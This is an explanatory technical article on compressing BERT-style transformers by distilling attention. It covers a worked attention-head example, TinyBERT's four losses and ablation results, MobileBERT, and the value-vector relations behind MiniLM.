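# Compressing transformer language models by matching attention distributions and value relations

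## Self-attention, distillation and the question of transfer

Attention distillation shrinks a transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models, by training a smaller model (the student) to imitate the attention of a large trained one (the teacher). Attention moves information between words by setting, for each word, how much the network draws on every other word. In *TinyBERT*, Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained students to reproduce these weightings piece by piece. In *MINILM*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020) added a second target, the relations between the vectors that attention passes along.

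Both methods compress BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) built at Google to read and classify text rather than to write it. BERT is now small and old, and its benchmark scores are only of historical interest. But the methods raise the still relevant question of how much of a teacher's attention actually transfers when a student improves by imitating it.

### One attention head, worked through

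A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the vector that a layer outputs for a token is that token's hidden state. Write the hidden states of an $n$-token text as the rows of a matrix $H$, with as many columns as the model is wide. An attention head multiplies $H$ by three learned matrices:

$$Q = HW^Q, \qquad K = HW^K, \qquad V = HW^V$$

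Each token thereby gets a query (its row of $Q$), a key (its row of $K$) and a value (its row of $V$). Queries and keys decide how strongly one token draws on another. Values are what it draws. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined them like this:

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = AV$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a query or key, and the matrix $S$ holds the attention scores. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to one. The result $A$ is the attention map, and its row $i$ is token $i$'s attention distribution.

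Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In BERT $d_k$ is 64, so the dot products would have a standard deviation of 8, and a softmax over such numbers puts nearly all its weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves almost no gradient for training. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

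Take the sentence "birds eat seeds" and a toy head with $d_k = 4$, so that the divisor is 2. Suppose the three projections give these vectors:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | (0, 2, 2, −2) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| eat | (2, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 2) |
| seeds | (0, 0, 2, −2) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |

The query of "eat" has dot products 2, 0 and 4 with the three keys, which gives scores of 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, with a total of 11.11, so the weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. "Eat" draws mostly on "seeds". The same steps for the other two tokens complete the attention map:

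| | on birds | on eat | on seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| eat | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| seeds | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |

The head's output for "eat" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.245 × (2, 0, 0, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 2, 0, 2) + 0.665 × (2, 0, 2, 0), or about (1.82, 0.18, 1.33, 0.18).

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix, the output projection. The layer then adds the result to the incoming hidden states, normalises the sum, and passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network, followed by another addition and normalisation. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention.

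The literature repeatedly uses two sizes of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and width 768, while BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and width 1024. Each head is 64 wide in both models and produces one attention map per text, for a total of 144 maps in the base model and 384 in the large one. Devlin and colleagues trained both by picking 15% of the tokens in a text, blanking out most of those, and having the model predict the originals. The model also had to judge whether one passage followed another. To use BERT for a particular task, an engineer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

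### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A classifier produces a raw number $z_i$ (a logit) for each possible answer, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct answer. In distillation the student learns from the teacher's whole set of probabilities, the soft targets, because the wrong answers carry information too. A photograph of a BMW has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance than of passing for a carrot. Since these small probabilities are often too small to affect training, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

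$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature flattens the distribution and gives its small differences more influence on training. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained normally and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. They then removed every example of the digit 3 from a student's training data. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They used only the large network's outputs to transfer what it had learned, and did not try to match anything inside the networks.

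Any such training needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher, and two measures dominate. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between two sets of numbers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, here the teacher's $p$ and the student's $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows fastest where the student gives little weight to something the teacher weights heavily. Suppose a student's row for "eat" puts one third of its attention on each token. Its KL divergence from the teacher's row above is 0.266. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.309, so the order matters.

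Mean squared error on the scores and KL divergence between the attention distributions can also disagree badly. If the student's even row comes from scores of 1, 1 and 1, their mean squared error against the teacher's 1, 0 and 2 is 0.67. Adding 10 to each of the student's scores raises the error to 100.67 but leaves the KL divergence unchanged, because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change its softmax. Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperature the gradient from soft targets approaches $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ the number of classes. That is the gradient of squared error on the logits, up to a constant factor, but only if each model's logits average zero, which rules out adding a constant to all of them.

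In task-specific distillation, engineers fine-tune the teacher on one task and then train the student to imitate it on that task. In task-agnostic distillation, the student imitates the pretrained teacher on general text, and users can then fine-tune the student as they would BERT. Task-specific distillation can be very effective, but it requires fine-tuning the large model for each new task, which Wang and colleagues give as their reason for preferring task-agnostic distillation in MiniLM. TinyBERT uses both methods, one after the other.

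Most results in this field come from a few benchmarks. GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *GLUE*) averages a model's scores on nine English sentence-understanding tasks. In MNLI, one of the nine, the model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoLA (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018, *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*), it must judge whether a sentence is grammatical. CoLA is scored by a correlation that is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers. In SQuAD 2.0 (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018, *Know What You Don't Know*), the model must answer questions about a paragraph and abstain when the paragraph supports no answer. A system that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100 on the test set.

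DistilBERT is the natural baseline for the methods that follow because its training does not match the teacher's attention maps. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) kept BERT-base's width and halved its depth to six layers. They initialised the student with every other teacher layer and trained it task-agnostically on a sum of three losses. The main loss fits the teacher's soft targets for masked words, and the second is BERT's masked-language-modelling loss. The third aligns the direction of the student's hidden states with the teacher's, so DistilBERT learns from the teacher's internal representations as well as its outputs, although it is often described as learning from outputs alone.

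The student had 66 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million, and ran about 60% faster. It averaged 77.0 on GLUE's development sets, compared with 79.5 for BERT-base. The drop was larger on RTE, a small entailment task, where accuracy fell from 69.3 to 59.9.

When Sanh and colleagues removed one training term at a time, the GLUE average dropped by 2.96 points without the soft targets, 1.46 without the hidden-state loss and 0.31 without word prediction. Starting from random weights instead of copied layers lowered it by 3.69 points, more than removing any single term. Copied layers include their attention heads, so a method with no attention loss may still transfer attention patterns to the student. A fair test of attention matching therefore has to account for how the student's weights were initialized.

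### Why internals are harder to imitate than outputs

A student's outputs can be compared directly with its teacher's because both models assign a probability to every token in the same vocabulary. Their internals are harder to compare. Subtracting a hidden state of 384 numbers from one of 768 requires an extra step, such as applying a learned matrix that converts one size to the other. A student with six layers also has no obvious counterpart for each of the teacher's twelve, so the designer must choose a layer mapping, the rule that says which teacher layer each student layer imitates. Attention maps are appealing targets largely because they avoid the problem of width, since the map for an $n$-token text is $n$ by $n$ however wide the head is. But if the student has 12 heads per layer and the teacher has 16, four of the teacher's maps in each layer have no counterpart in the student.

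Even equal head counts hide a difficulty, because heads have no natural order. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the output of a layer's $h$ heads as a sum:

$$\mathrm{MHA}(H) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i V_i W_i^O$$

where $W_i^O$ is the slice of the output projection that belongs to head $i$. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The twelve heads of a BERT-base layer can stand in 479,001,600 different orders, and the layer computes the same function in all of them. "Head 5" is a storage position.

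The function a model computes does not fully determine its number of heads either. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head is equivalent to two heads with the same attention map, one contributing a fraction $\alpha$ of the output and the other $1-\alpha$. So a model with 16 heads might compute the same function as a model with 12 heads, with some of those heads duplicated, but we can't tell from the number of heads alone.

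Different weights can also produce the same behaviour within each head. Li and Shen show that multiplying $W^Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$, and $W^K$ by the transpose of its inverse, leaves every attention score unchanged, even though the queries and keys themselves can look completely different. Similarly, replacing $V$ with $VM$ and the output projection $W^O$ with $M^{-1}W^O$ leaves their product unchanged. But this changes the dot products between value vectors unless $M$ only rotates or reflects, so two heads with identical behaviour can have different relations among their values. A loss that matches those relations therefore constrains the student more than identical behaviour requires, which may help training or may waste some of the student's capacity.

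The lack of a fixed order among attention heads hardly matters in practice if the student starts from random weights and has as many heads as the teacher. The student's heads are interchangeable at the outset, so any one-to-one pairing works equally well, and training then creates the correspondence. Order becomes a problem when the head counts differ or the student's heads already have learned functions. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) addresses the second case for models whose heads are arranged differently because they started from different random weights. Its method correlates the features of every possible pair of heads, then solves an assignment problem to find the best overall pairing. Distillation methods that pair heads by position skip this step.

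### Three senses of carrying attention across

"The student learned the teacher's attention" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. The weakest claim is that the teacher's attention served as a *training signal*, meaning that imitating it made the student better at its tasks. Researchers test this by comparing the scores of two students that differ only in the attention loss. A *pattern match* means that, on new text, the student's attention distributions resemble the teacher's more closely than those of a student trained without the loss. A *functional match* means that paired heads do the same job. Attention maps alone cannot establish this, because a head's effect also depends on its values and its output projection. If all three value vectors in the toy head above were set to zero, its attention map would still match perfectly, but the head would be useless.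 Researchers can test for a functional match by intervening, for instance by silencing a head in each model and checking whether the same abilities suffer.

Work on ordinary distillation gives good reason to distinguish a student's improvement from its resemblance to the teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) separated a student's fidelity (how well it matches the teacher's predictions) from its generalisation (how well it does on unseen data). They found that a student's predictions could differ considerably from the teacher's even when the student had the capacity to match them exactly. When teacher and student were the same size, matching the teacher less closely could help the student generalise. With large ensembles as teachers, however, closer matching improved accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites a finding that some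 of the benefits of distillation remain even when the teacher's pattern across classes is random, so they do not depend entirely on the information in the teacher's wrong answers.

The gap also appears in newer language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger ones. Their smallest Qwen student gained 10.4% on mathematical reasoning, yet across students they found no statistically significant link in mathematics between performance and agreement with the teacher's answers. Good students also did not reliably reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. This last result is weaker evidence because they compared reasoning using BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, and the same derivation can be written in different words. All of these studies compare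 outputs rather than attention.

An invented example shows how attention can transfer in one of the three senses without the other two. A team trains two six-layer students on the same text from the same random weights. One learns only from the output probabilities of the teacher, BERT-base. The other also gets an attention loss on its last layer for the first fifth of training. On MNLI the first student reaches 80% and the second 82%, and the gap persists across repeated runs, so the attention loss was a useful training signal. The team then compares last-layer attention maps on fresh text. Both students' maps have an average KL divergence of 0.9 from the teacher's, and no pairing of heads brings one student closer than the other, so there is no pattern match. The team also silences heads one at a time. Silencing a last-layer head in the teacher that links pronouns to the nouns they stand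 for lowers its accuracy on sentences with pronouns by 15 points. Silencing any single head in the second student's last layer does not change its accuracy on those sentences, so there is no functional match either. In this example, the loss helped early in training by pushing the lower layers towards hidden states that made useful attention scores easy to compute, and those hidden states stayed useful after the last layer's heads had taken on other roles.

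## Matching attention maps: TinyBERT and its forerunners

### Why the maps looked worth copying

Copying a teacher's attention makes sense only if the maps contain something a small model would struggle to learn alone. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base to study its 144 attention heads. They then tested each head as a parser on hand-parsed newspaper text, taking the word that received the most attention as its prediction. Although BERT was never trained to parse, one head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. The best fixed rule, always picking the word two places to the left, scored 40.0%. Another head in the same layer linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7% for a fixed rule. A head in layer 5 found the right earlier mention for 65% of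 expressions that referred back to something, close to the 69% of a hand-written rule system.

These are the best cases, and no single head parsed well overall. The best head reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. For noun compounds, the best head beat the fixed rule by 0.2 points. The syntactic information in BERT's attention is spread over many heads. A small classifier that combined all the maps with word embeddings found the right parent word 77% of the time, compared with 30% when the maps came from a BERT whose layers had random weights. A student that copied only the best two or three heads would therefore miss most of this information.

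Much of BERT's attention also seems to do nothing. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it goes to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues interpret this as what a head does when it has nothing to contribute. In the direct-object head, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to the separator also barely affect BERT's predictions. A student trained to match every attention map learns this pattern too, which has some use, since it should learn when a head has nothing to contribute. But attending to the separator is harmless only if the separator's value vector adds little to the output, and an attention map contains no information about that.

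### From image networks to BERT

Attention transfer is older than BERT and began with a different kind of attention. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) worked with convolutional image networks, which have no queries or keys. Each layer holds a stack of activation grids. They squared the activations and summed them across the stack to get one grid showing where in the image the layer responded most. They then rescaled each grid to unit length, a step they call important for success, and penalised the distance between the student's and teacher's grids.

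On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a student with 0.2 million parameters had an error rate of 8.77% when trained alone and 7.93% with attention transfer from a teacher with 0.7 million. Matching the full activations, which the attention maps summarize, gave 8.51%, and it was also worse than attention transfer for the other three teacher–student pairs tested. Ordinary distillation did better than both methods for this pair, at 7.41%, and adding attention transfer to it did not help (7.51%), but the combination gave the lowest error for the other three pairs.

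*Attention-Guided Answer Distillation for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to attention weights in a language model. The system, which predates BERT, answers questions about a passage and attends from each passage word to the words of the question. The teacher was an ensemble of 12 separately trained copies of the model, and the student was a single copy of the same size. The attention loss was the squared difference between the student's attention distributions and the average of the teacher's twelve. Matching attention was appealing partly because attention distributions take less storage than hidden states, since a question has far fewer words than a hidden state has numbers. Removing the attention loss lowered the student's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 87.5 to 87.0 on the first version of SQuAD, and from 61.3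 to 60.4 on a version with a misleading sentence added to each passage. Removing the soft targets lowered the scores more, by 0.7 and 1.2 points. Training on attention first and on answers afterwards worked slightly worse than using all the losses together, although TinyBERT and MobileBERT both later adopted the staged order.

The first careful test on BERT came in the same year as TinyBERT. Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, compressed a fine-tuned BERT-base into six layers, one task at a time. They compared each row of each head's attention map with the teacher's using KL divergence, because they wanted a loss that treats the row as a whole distribution instead of a list of separate errors. The student started from every second layer of the pretrained BERT-base, so its heads were already in the teacher's order. Their results on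 four GLUE tasks include two paraphrase tasks, QQP and MRPC:

| Training | CoLA | QQP | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, labels only | 44.56 | 90.58 | 76.23 | 59.93 |
| Six layers, soft targets | 41.72 | 90.61 | 77.21 | 62.46 |
| Six layers, soft targets and attention | 43.70 | 91.32 | 83.58 | 67.15 |
| Teacher | 60.16 | 91.44 | 83.09 | 67.51 |

The students in the second and third rows differ only in the attention loss, so the gains are good evidence that the teacher's attention works as a training signal. They are large on MRPC and RTE, which have only a few thousand training examples each. On CoLA, however, the student trained with the attention loss still scored below one trained on labels alone.

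Aguilar and colleagues also saw that matching attention maps does not guarantee matching outputs, so they added a loss on the hidden state of the token BERT uses for classification. When they trained all the layers at once, the added loss slightly lowered three of the four scores. Training from the bottom layer upwards worked better on CoLA, where one such schedule reached 46.09.

A year later, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *MobileBERT*, avoided the matching problems by designing the teacher around the student. Both models have 24 layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers between layers, so each student layer and head has one counterpart in the teacher. Cutting the teacher from 16 heads to four did not lower its F1 on SQuAD, which was 88.1 with 16 heads and 88.3 with four. The student learned by minimizing the KL divergence between paired attention distributions and the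 squared error between paired layer outputs. Sun and colleagues suspected that the teacher's internals might not be the best solution for a much smaller model, so in two of their three training schedules they dropped these losses after a first phase and continued with word prediction and soft targets. The final student had 25.3 million parameters and scored 0.6 points below BERT-base on GLUE.

But pretraining that special teacher took 500,000 steps on 256 of Google's AI processors. Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Compact Biomedical Transformers*, wanted a biomedical MobileBERT but had no biomedical teacher of the right shape and could not repeat the distillation, so they trained the published student further on biomedical text.

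### TinyBERT's four losses

TinyBERT uses an ordinary BERT-base as its teacher. The smaller of its two students has four layers, a hidden size of 312 and 14.5 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 109 million. It keeps the teacher's 12 heads per layer so that each of its attention maps can be matched to one of the teacher's. Its four layers imitate teacher layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, a mapping that performed better than two alternatives.

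The attention loss compares scores, before the softmax. With $h$ heads per layer, and with "stu" and "tea" marking student and teacher,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{MSE}\left(S_i^{\mathrm{stu}},\, S_i^{\mathrm{tea}}\right)$$

Each student head imitates the teacher head with the same number. The student starts from random weights, so this pairing is as good as any other.

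The hidden-state loss compares what the paired layers output. The student's vectors have 312 numbers and the teacher's 768, so a learned matrix $W_h$ converts between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hidn}} = \mathrm{MSE}\left(H^{\mathrm{stu}}W_h,\, H^{\mathrm{tea}}\right)$$

Training adjusts $W_h$ together with the student, which no longer needs it afterwards. The embedding loss has the same form, with a conversion matrix of its own, and applies to the vectors $E$ that enter the first layer:

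$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{embd}} = \mathrm{MSE}\left(E^{\mathrm{stu}}W_e,\, E^{\mathrm{tea}}\right)$$

The prediction loss is the usual soft-target loss, a cross-entropy between the two models' output probabilities. Jiao and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 worked well, so they did not flatten the probabilities. All four losses have equal weight.

These losses overlap. A student layer's hidden states depend on its attention, so the hidden-state loss also sends gradients into the queries and keys. A student trained without the attention loss therefore still gets indirect information about where the teacher attends. The embedding loss, however, affects only the token vectors below the first layer and sends no gradients into the layers.

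### Two stages and twenty variants of every example

TinyBERT's training begins with general distillation. The unmodified BERT-base processes English Wikipedia, about 2.5 billion words, and the student is trained to match its embeddings, attention scores and hidden states over three passes through the text. Jiao and colleagues did not train the student to predict masked words at this stage, because in early experiments the prediction loss added nothing to the other losses.

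Task-specific distillation then repeats the process with a fine-tuned teacher. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's internals, making 20 passes over the task data for most tasks and 50 for CoLA. It then makes three final passes using only the prediction loss. Nothing in that loss directly penalizes differences between the student's attention maps and the teacher's, so the finished model's maps may have drifted from those it learned to copy.

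Since task datasets are often small, Jiao and colleagues made 20 altered copies of every training example. Each word had a 0.4 probability of being replaced. If BERT's vocabulary contains the whole word, the candidate replacements are BERT's 15 most likely predictions for that position. If BERT would split the word into pieces, the candidates are the 15 nearest words in GloVe, an older table of word vectors. A replacement can change the right answer, as when "dull" becomes "great" in a film review. This matters less than in ordinary training because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the altered sentence.

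The full method averages 75.6 on four development sets, two from MNLI and one each from MRPC and CoLA. The average falls to 72.5 without general distillation, 68.5 without task-specific distillation, and 68.4 without augmentation. Augmenting the data with altered examples thus adds 7.2 points, more than any single loss.

General distillation also works surprisingly well as a substitute for pretraining. A student trained only to match BERT's internals, then fine-tuned normally, averaged 61.1, while a BERT of the same size with normal pretraining averaged 63.9. When Jiao and colleagues applied task-specific distillation to both, without augmentation, the first model's average rose to 68.4 and the normally pretrained model's fell to 63.6. They explain the drop by saying that the pretrained model's attention and hidden states had developed differently from the teacher's, and that forcing them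 to match disturbed what the model had learned. Head order could contribute, since TinyBERT's loss pairs the pretrained model's heads with the teacher's by position, but the experiment can't separate this effect from a mismatch in the hidden states.

### Scores or maps as the target

TinyBERT's squared-error loss on attention scores pushes the student to reproduce constant offsets in the teacher's scores, even though the softmax cancels them. If the teacher's scores for one token are (2, 0, 0) and the student's are (5, 3, 3), the KL divergence is 0 but the mean squared error is 9. Such offsets arise easily in BERT because it adds the same learned bias vector to every key in a head, which shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount.

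The two losses also distribute their effort differently within a row. For a row of $n$ tokens, their gradients with respect to the student's score for token $j$ are

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial s_j^{\mathrm{stu}}} = a_j^{\mathrm{stu}} - a_j^{\mathrm{tea}}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MSE}}{\partial s_j^{\mathrm{stu}}} = \frac{2}{n}\left(s_j^{\mathrm{stu}} - s_j^{\mathrm{tea}}\right)$$

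where $a$ is an attention weight and $s$ a score. If both models give a token almost no attention, KL divergence has almost no gradient there, however far apart the scores are. Suppose the teacher's scores are (6, 0, −4) and the student's (6, −4, 0). Nearly all the attention goes to the first token in both, and the KL divergence is about 0.01. The squared error is 10.67, because the student has the order of the other two tokens backwards. Whether that order is worth learning is unclear. It makes no difference to the head's output on this text, but it might reflect something about the teacher's queries and keys that matters on another.

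Jiao and colleagues say they matched attention scores because doing so converged faster and performed better in their experiments than matching the attention weights, which are the softmax output. They report no figures. Squared error is the only attention loss they define, so their comparison gives little evidence about how matching scores with squared error compares with matching weights with KL divergence.

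Squared error on attention weights might do badly simply because its values are so small. Suppose that in a 128-token text the teacher puts half of a token's attention on one word and spreads the rest evenly, while the student spreads all of it evenly. The mean squared error between the weights is 0.0019, and the KL divergence is 1.74. If the teacher's scores are 4.84 for the favoured word and 0 elsewhere, and the student's are all 0, the mean squared error between the scores is 0.18, nearly a hundred times larger than between the weights. TinyBERT gives every loss equal weight, so a term as small as 0.0019 could easily have little effect next to the hidden-state loss.

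Later work offers some evidence on the KL version but doesn't compare the two versions cleanly. Rohanian and colleagues distilled BioBERT, a BERT with further training on biomedical papers, in several ways. Their TinyBioBERT follows TinyBERT's recipe, and their CompactBioBERT uses KL divergence on attention maps. CompactBioBERT scored higher on all eight of their entity-recognition datasets, but it also had 65 million parameters to TinyBioBERT's 15 million and started from copied teacher layers instead of random weights. A fairer comparison is with their DistilBioBERT, which has the same size and starting weights as CompactBioBERT but no attention loss. CompactBioBERT scored higher than DistilBioBERT on three of the eight datasets and lower on five, and their averages were within 0.1 points of each other. CompactBioBERT did better at extracting relations between proteins and chemicals, scoring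 52.46 against 49.79. The two models also differed in their hidden-state losses and loss weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention matching.

The squared-error method remained in use, at least in medicine. In *Lightweight Transformers for Clinical Natural Language Processing*, Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues (2023) used it to train a student with the same four layers and width of 312, starting from random weights, on hospital notes.

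### A narrow head cannot copy every score

The student has 12 heads but is only 312 wide, so each head has 312/12 = 26 dimensions, while each of the teacher's heads has 64. This limits how closely the student can match the teacher's scores. A head's score matrix is the product of an $n \times d_k$ query matrix and a $d_k \times n$ key matrix, divided by a constant, so its rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed $d_k$. On a text longer than 26 tokens, the teacher's matrix can have a rank above 26, in which case no student weights can reproduce it exactly.

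The Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest possible error. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of the teacher's score matrix, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it. Then for any 26-dimensional student head,

$$\mathrm{MSE} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r=27}^{64}\sigma_r^2$$

where singular values beyond the matrix's rank count as zero. How much this matters depends on how quickly the singular values shrink. If all 64 were equal, the student would miss at least 38/64 of the total, or 59% of the teacher's mean squared score. If each were 10% smaller than the one before, the unavoidable loss would be about 0.4%. Jiao and colleagues do not report the singular values, so the limit is certain but its practical cost is unknown.

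A narrow head can copy attention maps more easily than raw scores. Because the softmax ignores a constant added to a row, a 26-dimensional head can sometimes match the map of a teacher whose scores have rank 27. Exact copying saves only one dimension this way, but approximate copying can need far fewer. For example, two dimensions are enough to approximate a head that always attends to the next token, in a text of any length, even if the teacher produces the same map from scores of rank 64. If the tokens' keys lie in order around part of a circle and each query points at the key of the following token, the scores peak at that token. Lengthening the vectors then concentrates the attention there as sharply as desired.

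In principle, then, KL divergence suits narrow students better than squared error. Squared error makes the student use the 26 dimensions of each head to fit whatever contributes most to the size of the scores, which may include row offsets that the softmax removes. The difference in head size between student and teacher is even larger in MobileBERT. If the four heads divide each layer's attention width evenly, each has 32 dimensions in the student and 256 in the teacher, but MobileBERT's KL loss does not require their scores to agree. TinyBERT's larger student, with six layers and the full width of 768, has 64-dimensional heads like its teacher and doesn't face this limit.

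### What happens when a loss is missing

Jiao and colleagues retrained the four-layer student with some of the losses removed. MNLI appears twice because it has two development sets, one drawn from the same kinds of text as its training data and one from different kinds.

| Training | MNLI, same | MNLI, different | MRPC | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 82.8 | 82.9 | 85.8 | 50.8 | 75.6 |
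| No embedding loss | 82.3 | 82.3 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 74.1 |
| No prediction loss | 80.5 | 81.0 | 84.3 | 48.2 | 73.5 |
| No hidden-state loss | 81.7 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 72.9 |
| No attention loss | 79.9 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 41.1 | 71.0 |
| Neither attention nor hidden states | 71.7 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 11.2 | 56.3 |

The attention loss is the most valuable single loss here. Removing it lowers the average score by 4.6 points, compared with 2.7 for removing the hidden-state loss, and lowers the score on every dataset. The hidden-state loss was still training the student's attention indirectly, so the 4.6 points measure what direct matching adds. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop of about three points on MNLI, which has large development sets.

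The results across tasks fit the original motivation only loosely. Jiao and colleagues hoped that matching attention would transfer the linguistic knowledge that Clark and colleagues had found, and more than half of the average drop does come from CoLA, the grammar task. But CoLA scores drop sharply after almost any ablation, falling by 7.1 points without hidden states, 10.0 without general distillation and 21.0 without augmentation. A student that does worse on CoLA may have lost some syntax that BERT's heads encode, or it may just be less well trained.

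The student trained without the prediction loss learned from the human labels on the original training set instead of the teacher's probabilities. Its final phase of training therefore also lacked the augmented data, which may account for some of the 2.1-point drop.

The 56.3 in the last row is the most misleading figure because it overstates the value of matching attention and hidden states together. Removing both losses lowers the score by 19.3 points, whereas removing them separately lowers it by 4.6 and 2.7, but much of the gap comes from the starting point. General distillation uses no prediction loss, so without the two layer losses only the embedding loss remains, and it cannot train the layers above it. All four transformer layers therefore reached the task-specific stage with their random initial weights and had to learn English and the task together from the task data alone. Jiao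 and colleagues also attribute the collapse to this poor initialisation.

A fairer baseline would replace the missing imitation with ordinary pretraining. A BERT of the same size pretrained this way averaged 63.9 after fine-tuning, 7.6 points above the nearly untrained student, even though it had no augmented data. The full TinyBERT method without augmentation averaged 68.4, so all of its losses and both of its stages together add 4.5 points over ordinary pretraining.

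## Matching value relations: MiniLM

An attention map shows how much each token attends to the others, but not what information it gets from them. MiniLM therefore keeps the attention loss and adds a second loss that matches the relations between value vectors.

### What an attention map leaves undetermined

Replacing the three value vectors in the toy head from "birds eat seeds" with copies of (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves its attention map unchanged. But because the weights in each row sum to one, the head outputs (1, 0, 0, 0) for every token, whatever the weights are. A student with this head would have an attention loss of zero but would move no information between tokens.

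Real heads are less extreme, but their value vectors do vary. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output for token $i$ as

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $a_{ij}$ the attention weight and $b^V$ a learned bias. A token's contribution thus depends on the length of $f(x_j)$ as well as on its weight. They measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. In the average head, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest, so two tokens with equal attention weights could contribute very different amounts.

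For the separator token, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attend heavily to the separator tend to receive little from it. This supports Clark and colleagues' view that such heads are idle. Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and its vector length was 0.75, whereas frequency rank had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through its values, and a loss on attention maps gives the student no direct information about this.

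Conversely, different maps can give the same output. Suppose a head is one number wide and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. More generally, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for a text of $n$ tokens and a head of width $d_v$, a row of the map can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the head's output or the row's sum. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions still gives a valid attention distribution. BERT's heads are 64 wide, so a 512-token text leaves at least 447 such directions.

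Brunner and colleagues then removed the part of each attention map that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. It matched the original map exactly on texts shorter than 64 tokens, but correlated with it less as texts got longer. The heavy attention to the separator in BERT's middle layers did not appear in effective attention.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that this analysis ignores how a head produces its map. It finds that whether the weights can be recovered depends strongly on the size of the key vectors. A head with small key vectors can't produce every valid map, which rules out some of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues counted.

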